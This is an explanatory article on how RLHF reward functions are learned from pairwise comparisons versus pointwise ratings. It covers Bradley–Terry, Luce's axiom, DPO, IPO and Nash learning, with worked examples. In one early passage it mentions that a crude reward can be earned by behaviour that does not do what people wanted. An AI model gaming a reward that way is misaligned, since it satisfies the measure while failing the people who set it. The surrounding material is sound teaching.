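# Learning reward functions from pairwise comparisons or pointwise ratings

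## Comparisons, ratings and reward functions

A reward function gives a number to each response an AI system might give to a prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers use reward functions to train language models. The model writes responses, the function scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can supply the number when it can check the answer, as in arithmetic or code that has to pass tests. Most requests have no such check. The quality of a poem or a piece of advice depends on how people judge it, so the number has to come from their judgements.

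Those judgements can be pairwise comparisons or pointwise ratings. In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes adding a degree ("slightly", "much"). In a pointwise rating, the rater reads one response alone and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as secondary data, even though ratings seem a more natural fit for a function that outputs numbers. The numbers are usually inferred from people's choices between responses.

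### Why developers learn a reward function

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains why one might learn a reward function from human judgements. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards higher reward, so someone has to specify the reward. Nobody knows how to write "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation can produce behaviour that earns the reward without doing what people wanted. A person could score every attempt instead, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to score.

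Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict people's judgements and used it to supply the reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered each query in three to five seconds on average. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks they tried. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were equally useful for learning.

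*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the method to a large language model. Its reward model, a network trained to predict which output the labelers would prefer, was then used as the reward function for a further round of reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

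Rating each response separately also takes fewer evaluations than comparing every pair in a large group. Many training algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and need a score for each one. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that scoring G candidates one at a time takes G evaluations. Scoring 16 candidates therefore takes 16 evaluations, while judging every pair would take 120. A judge that reads two candidates together may also reverse its verdict when their order changes, which would give the training contradictory signals about the same pair.

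### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. We can add a third response that gives only Ramaphosa's name, and call the three "outdated", "careful" and "bare". The figures that follow are invented.

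Suppose 100 raters judge each pair. The careful answer beats the bare one 73 times, the bare one beats the outdated one 88 times, and the careful one beats the outdated one 95 times. Each share estimates one value of the preference function p(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. This definition, in which the randomness comes from the choice of rater, is from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) instead defines the function from the dataset, as the fraction of comparisons between y and y′ under prompt x that y won. It treats this function as the basic object that comparison data encode, whether or not the preferences come from an underlying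 score.

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the score. It assumes a reward r such that

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula can also be inverted to get rewards from votes. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and under Bradley–Terry they equal the difference between the two rewards. The log-odds of 73%, 88% and 95% are about 1, 2 and 2.9. Rewards of 0 for the outdated answer, 2 for the bare one and 3 for the careful one reproduce all three percentages to the nearest whole number. Three scores have only two independent differences, so they cannot match every possible set of three percentages. If the careful answer had beaten the outdated one only 60 times, no set of scores would have matched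 the votes.

The idea is much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) considered people comparing handwriting specimens and supposed that each specimen has a place on one "psychological continuum". In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the model named after them, though Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Ernst Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 as a model of "playing strengths". The closely related Elo rating system, used in chess, predicts how often one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

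Real datasets do not hold 100 votes per pair. They typically hold one, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note, and one vote says nothing about a percentage. The reward model has to pool evidence across many prompts. It is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the dataset:

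−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. Take the bare answer against the outdated one. If the model gives both the same reward, the loss is 0.69 whichever way a vote went. With a lead of 2 for the bare answer, the loss is 0.13 for each of the 88 votes that agree and 2.13 for each of the 12 that disagree, an average of 0.37. Widening the lead to 4 raises the average to 0.50, because the 12 dissenting votes now cost more than the others save. The loss is lowest where the predicted percentage equals the observed one.

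The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions or the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary.

### From ratings to a score

On the other route, five raters score each response from 1 to 5. The outdated answer gets 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1; the bare one 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4; the careful one 5, 4, 5, 5 and 4. A regression reward model learns to predict these numbers directly, usually by minimising the squared error

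(r(x, y) − s)²,

where s is the rating. The mean minimises squared error, so a model that fits these data exactly outputs 1.2, 4.0 and 4.6. Here the level does matter: adding 10 to every output would make every prediction wrong.

Pairwise comparisons and pointwise ratings are both in current use. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried both for an image generator. They trained one reward model on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and another on human scores from a five-point scale. The second model assigns a probability to each score and outputs the probability-weighted average. They adopted ratings as the default, based on side-by-side sample images rather than a measured score.

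In the South African example, the two routes give the same order but different spacing. The step from outdated to bare is twice the step from bare to careful when rewards are fitted to comparisons, and nearly five times that step when they are fitted to ratings. A single comparison shows which response is better (ordinal information) but not how much better (cardinal information). The spacing of Bradley–Terry rewards comes from how often votes agree, and from the assumption that the logistic curve is the right way to convert that frequency into a spacing. The spacing of ratings rests on the assumption that raters use the scale in equal steps. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they do, since a score of 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than 5 out of 5.

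### From a score to a trained model

The spacing matters because of what happens next. RLHF does not simply pick the highest-scoring response. It trains a policy π, meaning the language model seen as a set of probabilities over responses, to maximise the KL-regularised objective

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over responses that π produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage, and τ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

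The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), or in short π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/τ),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π*. A constant added to all rewards cancels against Z(x), so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward does no harm at this stage.

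Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the second column below, and τ is 1.

| Response | Before training | Reward from comparisons | Probability after training | Reward from ratings | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 50% | 0 | 7% | 1.2 | 4% |
| Bare | 30% | 2 | 33% | 4.0 | 43% |
| Careful | 20% | 3 | 60% | 4.6 | 52% |

The two reward functions rank the answers in the same order but produce different trained models. Halving τ to 0.5 would raise the probability of the careful answer to 83% under the comparison rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so tuning τ can compensate for the overall scale of the rewards. It can't change the ratio of the gaps between the answers' rewards, so no choice of τ turns one of these trained models into the other.

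Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x). Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the Z(x) terms, so their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes a score for each response, but the score is now implicit in the policy's probabilities.

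### Two exchanges under one name

Azar and colleagues identify two approximations that RLHF relies on. The first is that pointwise rewards can substitute for pairwise preferences. This is the scalar assumption that one score per response explains the whole preference function. Whether it holds depends on people's preferences, not on what data anyone collects. The second is that a reward model stays accurate on the new responses the policy produces. DPO avoids the second approximation by training no reward model, but it keeps the first.

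Label conversion, by contrast, concerns the data. A developer who has ratings may turn them into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the winner, or may collect one kind of label when the other was wanted. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe several projects that deliberately converted ratings into comparisons, including one that built preference pairs from GPT-4's numerical ratings. They observe that pairing in such cases is a choice of algorithm, not a property of the feedback.

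Converting ratings into comparisons can give the wrong result even when the scalar assumption holds. Suppose every comparison follows the scores 0, 2 and 3 exactly, but the budget allows only one rating per response. A strict rater gives the careful answer 3 out of 5, and a generous rater gives the bare answer 4. Conversion records a win for the bare answer, although both raters would have chosen the careful one if they had seen both. Averaging over many raters would fix this error, but it would not help if everyone gave both answers 5 out of 5. The ratings would then record a tie, while comparisons would split 73 to 27. Conversely, raters might score three responses with perfect consistency but, when comparing pairs, prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, which no scalar score can reproduce.

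The field's terminology adds to the confusion because "pointwise" and "pairwise" may describe either the labels or the network's output. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, classify reward models by output. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chat models in production, also classifies them this way, so it calls a model trained entirely on pairs "pointwise".

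| Labels | What training fits | Output of the network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Differences of scores, by Bradley–Terry loss | One score per response | "Pointwise" model in *CharacterFlywheel* |
| Comparisons | The winner of each pair | One verdict per pair | "Pairwise" model in *CharacterFlywheel* |
| Ratings | The ratings, by squared error | One score per response | Image reward model of Xu and colleagues |
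| Ratings turned into comparisons | Differences of scores, by a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin | One score per response | GPT-4 ratings, described by Lee and colleagues |

### Three positions

Researchers who learn a score from comparisons hold that people compare more reliably than they rate, and that one number per response captures their preferences well enough to train on. Others, including Azar and colleagues, reject the single-number assumption as a foundation and define the training objective in terms of the pairwise preference function. A third group wants people to give cardinal judgements directly, arguing that comparisons don't record how much an improvement matters. Ratings are the familiar way to collect such judgements. Whitfill and Slocum, who argue for cardinal data but distrust five-point scales, instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with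 another, which gives each pair a cardinal label.

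## The case for learning one score per response from comparisons

Raters can choose the better of two answers with little effort because they don't have to learn a scale or remember what they rated a 4 last week. Pukdee and colleagues consider this one of the main attractions of comparison data.

Scores also summarize preferences compactly. Fang and colleagues point out that a table of preferences among n responses has n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities, while a Bradley–Terry model has n − 1 free parameters. Each vote therefore helps estimate preferences for many pairs, including pairs that nobody compared. Scores also guarantee that some response is at least as good as all the others, which a table of preferences does not.

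Reward models have to learn from few comparisons per response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with chatbot arenas, which rank whole language models by users' votes. In one arena, 130 models shared 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model instead computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so a vote on one response also affects the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues proved that a network trained this way recovers the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate, assuming that a true reward exists and varies smoothly with the embedding.

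### The product rule

Whether such a reward exists depends on the preferences, and there is an exact condition for it. Take three responses a, b and c to one prompt, and write L(a, b) for the log-odds that a rater prefers a to b. Under Bradley–Terry, L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b). Going round the triangle,

L(a, b) + L(b, c) + L(c, a) = [r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0,

because every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Taking exponentials turns the sum into the product rule:

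p(a ≻ b) · p(b ≻ c) · p(c ≻ a) = p(b ≻ a) · p(c ≻ b) · p(a ≻ c).

Each side is the probability that three independent raters, judging one pair each, give circular verdicts. Under the rule, circular verdicts can occur, but both directions must be equally likely.

The converse also holds if every pair has a known rate strictly between 0 and 1. Let c have reward 0 and every other response y have reward L(y, c). Applying the triangle condition to y, y′ and c then gives L(y, y′) = L(y, c) − L(y′, c) = r(y) − r(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the condition to I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955.

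When raters have compared only some of the pairs, longer loops have to be checked as well as triangles. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) proved in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that scores exist exactly when the product of the choice rates around every closed loop in the data is the same in both directions. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops, so scores can fit any rates, and the votes cannot show that the scalar assumption is false. They could only be evidence against a particular network, which has to fit all the prompts at once.

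### Luce's axiom and noisy judgements

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at the Bradley–Terry model in 1959 by considering choices among any number of options. His choice axiom says that if y belongs to a set B inside a larger set A, the chance of picking y from A equals the chance of picking anything in B from A, times the chance of picking y when only B is on offer. The ratio between two options' chances therefore does not depend on what else is available. *A stricter canon* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2024) restates Luce's theorem. If choice probabilities exist for every set and none is zero, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive value v(y) and people choose it with probability v(y) divided by the total value of the set. With two options and r = log v, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

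The outdated, bare and careful South African answers had rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so their values are 1, 7.4 and 20.1. Offered all three at once, raters would pick them about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5% of the time. Without the outdated answer, they would pick the careful one 73% of the time and the bare one 27%, as they did in the pairwise votes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if raters follow Luce's rule, the best-fitting reward for a response is, up to a shared constant, the logarithm of the probability that they would choose it from among all responses.

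Luce's axiom has a well-known counterexample. A commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus is then offered a blue bus, identical to the red one except for its colour. The axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, and the two buses are also equally likely, so the car's share falls to a third. One would expect it to stay near a half. This problem matters less with pairwise data, because the axiom places no restriction on choices between two options, and the restriction comes from the product rule instead.

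Bradley–Terry also follows from random-utility models, which assume noisy perception. Suppose a rater perceives each response as r(y) + ε(y), with error ε(y), and picks whichever seems better. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two errors follows the logistic curve, and the choices follow Bradley–Terry. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models are usually very similar once fitted. But Thurstone's model breaks the product rule even though it has one score per response, so choices that break the rule could still come from such a score, though not through the logistic curve.

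### What the training data have to look like

Pukdee and colleagues approach the question from the dataset. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a randomly drawn record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. They show that a Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and the score is r = log h.

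Their next theorem gives a way of producing data with this property. Suppose the winner is a draw from a distribution p₊(y | x) and the loser an independent draw from p₋(y | x). The odds that y beats y′ are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′)p₋(y). This has the required form with h = p₊/p₋, so the score is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

Conversely, for every Bradley–Terry preference function there is a pair of distributions like this that reproduces it, although a real dataset that fits the model may have arisen differently.

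A developer can achieve this independence by having one model write good responses and another write bad ones. Editing a bad answer into a good one breaks the independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat such pairs as a warning that Bradley–Terry may not fit. Independence guarantees that a score exists, but not that it measures quality. The ratio p₊/p₋ measures how much more likely a response is under the winners' source than under the losers'. If the good model also writes longer answers, length will raise the score.

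### When no score fits

Training returns a score even when none fits, and Pukdee and colleagues proved which one. Consider a pair on which raters split p to 1 − p, and suppose the model predicts q. The expected loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The entropy H(p) depends only on the votes, so training can reduce only the divergence between the votes and the predictions. Each pair's divergence is weighted by how often the pair appears in the dataset. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the preferences, and which model is closest depends on which pairs the raters saw.

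Suppose raters prefer a to b 80% of the time, b to c 80% of the time, and a to c 85% of the time. The first two rates each correspond to odds of 4 to 1, so the product rule requires odds of 16 to 1 for a over c, which is a rate of 16/17, or about 94%. Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, gives about 95%, so it doesn't match the observed 85% either.

If the three pairs have equal weight, the best fit makes each response's expected number of wins equal its observed number. Per round of three comparisons, a wins 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65 times, b wins 0.20 + 0.80 = 1, and c wins 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Score gaps of ln 3, about 1.10, between a and b and between b and c match all three totals. With these gaps, the model predicts win rates of 0.75 for a over b, 0.75 for b over c and 0.90 for a over c, so a's expected total is 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65. The scores still rank the responses a, b, c, but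 each predicted rate is off by five percentage points.

Different comparisons from the same raters would give different gaps.

| Pairs in the data | Gap between a and b | Gap between b and c | Predicted a over b | Predicted b over c | Predicted a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Only a–b and b–c | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Only a–c and b–c | 0.35 | 1.39 | 59% | 80% | 85% |
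| Observed rates | | | 80% | 80% | 85% |

The second and third datasets contain no loops. Bradley–Terry fits each of them perfectly and mispredicts only the pair that nobody compared.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues built an artificial preference function that no score could explain and trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. The learned scores approached the predicted projection, but the average error in the pairwise probabilities leveled off at 6.6 percentage points. When the preferences did follow Bradley–Terry, the average error fell to 2.8 points.

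A defender of the Bradley–Terry model can reply that it is at least a cautious compromise. Hamilton and colleagues show that it has the greatest entropy among all sets of preference rates with the same expected number of wins for each response, so it assumes, roughly, as little as possible beyond those totals. Measured violations of transitivity in real preferences help indicate how much accuracy the compromise loses.

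### How many comparisons a score needs

Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties determine how quickly a learned score ranks responses correctly. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the score ranks the pair correctly.

Connectivity determines how large that error is likely to be. Take any two candidate score functions, and compare how far they disagree on the pairs in the training data with how far they differ over the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. When it is low, two quite different scores can explain the votes almost equally well. Their bound on the share of correctly ordered pairs has the form

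accuracy ≥ P(|margin| ≥ k) − D · C/(k²λ),

for any threshold k, where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant and C is a term that shrinks as data accumulate.

In their simulations, scaling up the true rewards widened the margins but lowered the connectivity. Choosing losing responses that were nearly all very bad, or nearly all very good, also lowered connectivity and reduced accuracy. The error bound of Sun and colleagues suggests a related problem with lopsided pairs. When raters agree 95% of the time, a small error in the predicted probability produces about five times as large an error in the reward difference as it would if raters were evenly split.

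Pukdee and colleagues also trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses. Connectivity is in units of 0.0001.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
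| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, and they did worse than SHP despite having larger margins. This fits the theory, but the experiment covered only four datasets, and the best-performing one had the advantage of being tested on prompts like its own. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment measures agreement with that model's scores rather than with people.

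### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, even if the sizes of its rewards are distorted. Reward models are commonly used for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Replacing the true reward with any increasing transformation of it doesn't change which response is returned. In the a, b, c example, the fitted gaps were all wrong in some way, but every version ranked a first.

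On this view, the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose labelling each winner 1 and each loser 0, then training an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with, and the log-odds of that estimate serve as the score. In the a, b, c example, the win rates are 82.5%, 50% and 17.5%, so adjacent scores are 1.55 apart instead of the 1.10 under Bradley–Terry, and the order is the same. Because the classifier takes single responses as input, it can be any standard method, including decision trees.

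They also prove that a model which agrees with the annotations will mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak. Even for a model that matches 99% of the annotations, the proof guarantees the correct order on no more than 60% of pairs. Their argument relies more on experiments, which comprised over 12,000 runs with six base models and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with noise added to make between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They measured how much the simulated annotator's own score improved when each learned model picked the best of 500 responses.

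Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With noisier labels the classifiers did better, and their performance fell less as the noise increased. At a fixed, fairly high noise level, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The simulated annotators' noise followed the logistic curve exactly, as Bradley–Terry assumes, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods learn from limited, noisy data. Because every label was generated from a score, the experiment cannot show how well either method would handle preferences that fit no score.

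*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the version of this work published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also questions comparing only responses to the same prompt. Raters could instead judge whether an answer to a medical question is better than an answer to a coding question. In the longer version, Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt comparisons produce at least as many correct labels on average as same-prompt comparisons, if the scores for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap between scores is wider. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so they are easier to tell apart.

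In the experiments, cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models than same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. But the simulated annotators already had a scale that covered every prompt, while people may have no settled view on whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. Cross-prompt labels therefore require the stronger assumption that one scale holds across prompts as well as within each.

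### When the sizes matter

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them, as the South African answers showed. Dumoulin and colleagues write the gradient of expected reward as E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)], so each sampled response changes the model's parameters in proportion to its reward. The KL penalty subtracts τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from that weight, but the weight still includes the reward. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for a, b and c, and τ is 1. Training on the three datasets in the earlier table would make it produce a with probability 69%, 76% or 53%, although the raters' preferences were the same in all three.

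Sizes also matter when an action has uncertain results. Suppose one action always leads to b, while another leads to a or c with equal probability. If the rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, the safe action is better. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0, the gamble is better. Raters who never make mistakes would rank a, b and c the same way in both cases. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove more generally that comparisons cannot determine the best policy if they reveal only the order, or if nobody knows the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. If the curve is known, the sizes can be recovered, but only because raters sometimes disagree.

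When those conditions do hold, Wang and colleagues show that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from rewards. They place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and the human raters. The interface keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the raters' answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of some behaviour, the interface checks whether those functions nearly agree on how much better the behaviour is than a fixed baseline. If they do, it returns that difference without consulting the raters. If they don't, it has raters compare the behaviour with the baseline many times, converts the share of comparisons the behaviour wins into a reward difference, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

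If the algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with the true rewards. The number of questions to raters depends on how complex the reward function may be and how accurate the answers must be, but not on how long the algorithm runs. This is a strong argument for the scalar approach, because any method designed for rewards can work with comparisons.

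The method can still require many questions. The bound on their number grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the choice curve over the range of possible reward differences. For the logistic curve, widening that range from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 870, because raters who nearly always agree provide little information about the size of the reward difference. The method also relies on repeated votes on the same comparison, which ordinary preference datasets lack, and assumes that a reward function generated the preferences. For preferences that no reward function generated, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of maximising reward.

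## The case for keeping preferences pairwise

Training can also use the preference function directly, without first turning it into a reward. Azar and colleagues propose to maximise

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy π generates y, while y′ comes from μ, the fixed distribution that produced the responses raters compared. Ψ is any non-decreasing function that maps a win probability to a payoff. ΨPO stands for Ψ-preference optimisation, and its KL penalty is the same as in RLHF.

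### Reward maximisation as a special case

Let Ψ(p) be the log-odds of p, and suppose Bradley–Terry is true. The payoff for beating y′ is then r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over the comparison distribution gives

r(y) − E[r(y′)].

The second term is the same for every y, so it doesn't change the best policy. The rest is the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. Anyone who maximises a Bradley–Terry reward has therefore, perhaps unintentionally, chosen log-odds as the payoff.

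Log-odds are an odd choice near certainty. Raising a response's win probability from 98% to 99% earns as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. Take two responses, with y always preferred to y′. The optimal policy satisfies

π(y′)/π(y) = π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y) · exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))/τ),

and an infinite reward gap makes the right side zero for every τ. The policy never produces y′, however high the developer sets the price of moving away from the reference.

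Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though few real preferences are. If raters prefer y 80% of the time, three labels all favour y with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all favour y′ with probability 0.008. More than half of these samples would therefore imply an infinite reward gap. Datasets typically have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous, so every sample would imply an infinite gap.

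Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses, comparing each pair once. One response won both its comparisons, and DPO learned to produce only that response at every τ they tried. In a second test, one response never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero. Responses that never win are likely to be common, since most responses in a large dataset appear only once or twice.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also defends ordinary RLHF. A separate reward model would need an infinite gap between its outputs to fit unanimous votes, but in practice regularisation keeps the gap finite. The resulting underfitting keeps the trained policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no reward model, although stopping training early can replace some of it. The defence is plausible, but it means that how far the policy moves depends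 on how long the reward model was trained and with what regularisation, as well as on τ, the weight of the KL penalty.

### Identity preference optimisation

A bounded payoff removes the problem at its source. Azar and colleagues set Ψ(p) = p, which turns the first term of the objective into the probability that the policy beats μ. They call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Write g(y) for the expected win rate of y against responses drawn from μ. The optimum has the familiar form

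π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ).

Training on a fixed dataset takes three further steps. First, dividing the optimum for y by the optimum for y′ and taking logarithms gives

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair is optimal, so one could minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

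In the second step, Azar and colleagues replace the unobserved difference g(y) − g(y′) with a single vote, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For any one pair this is wrong on average, because the mean of the vote is p(y ≻ y′). But h splits into one term for y and another for y′. Across the dataset, each response's term is matched with votes against opponents drawn from μ, and those votes average to g. The loss using votes therefore differs from the loss using g only by a constant, provided both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ.

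Third, each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first and a target of 1/τ, and once with the loser first and a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant,

where h now means h(y_w, y_l). IPO pulls the winner's lead towards 1/(2τ) and penalises anything beyond it. The DPO loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

In an example with two responses, the first always beats the second, and the reference policy and comparison sampling are both uniform. Half the time the winner is compared with itself, which counts as half a win, so its expected win rate is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 0.75. The loser's is 0.25. IPO therefore gives the winner probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in all three cases.

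The linear payoff also has a drawback. It gives the same credit for raising a response's win rate from 98% to 99%, which halves its losses, as for raising it from 50% to 51%.

### A score that depends on the opposition

IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it still assigns one number, g(y), to each response. Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF could optimise the same objective with g(y) as the reward. Unlike a true Bradley–Terry reward, g(y) depends on which other responses are in the comparison distribution.

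*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to none. Against a colour drawn uniformly from the three, red wins 63% of the time, blue 57% and green 30%. Without green, blue leads red by 55% to 45%. If red and blue are drawn equally often, red has the higher win rate whenever green makes up more than 20% of the draws.

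Pukdee and colleagues showed that when Bradley–Terry does not fit, its rewards also depend on which pairs raters compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the fitted rewards reproduce the win rates g(y). The rewards and win rates therefore rank responses identically and differ only in spacing. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 synthetic votes. RLHF produced red almost every time when three colours were on offer, but switched to blue when green was removed.

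This equivalence casts doubt on one test that favoured IPO. Azar and colleagues built a preference table in which one response beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two, while another response beats every rival 75% of the time. They report that DPO picked the first response and IPO the second. With every pair sampled equally often, an exact Bradley–Terry fit would also have favoured the second, whose average win rate is 69%, compared with 50% for the first. The difference must have come from the sampling or the optimisation rather than from the two methods' ideal solutions.

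### Training against every opponent

A policy can avoid dependence on a fixed opponent by preparing for all of them. In Nash learning from human feedback, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads both responses and outputs the probability that the first wins. They then look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. This describes a game in which each of two players chooses a policy, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Because the game treats the players alike, an optimal policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

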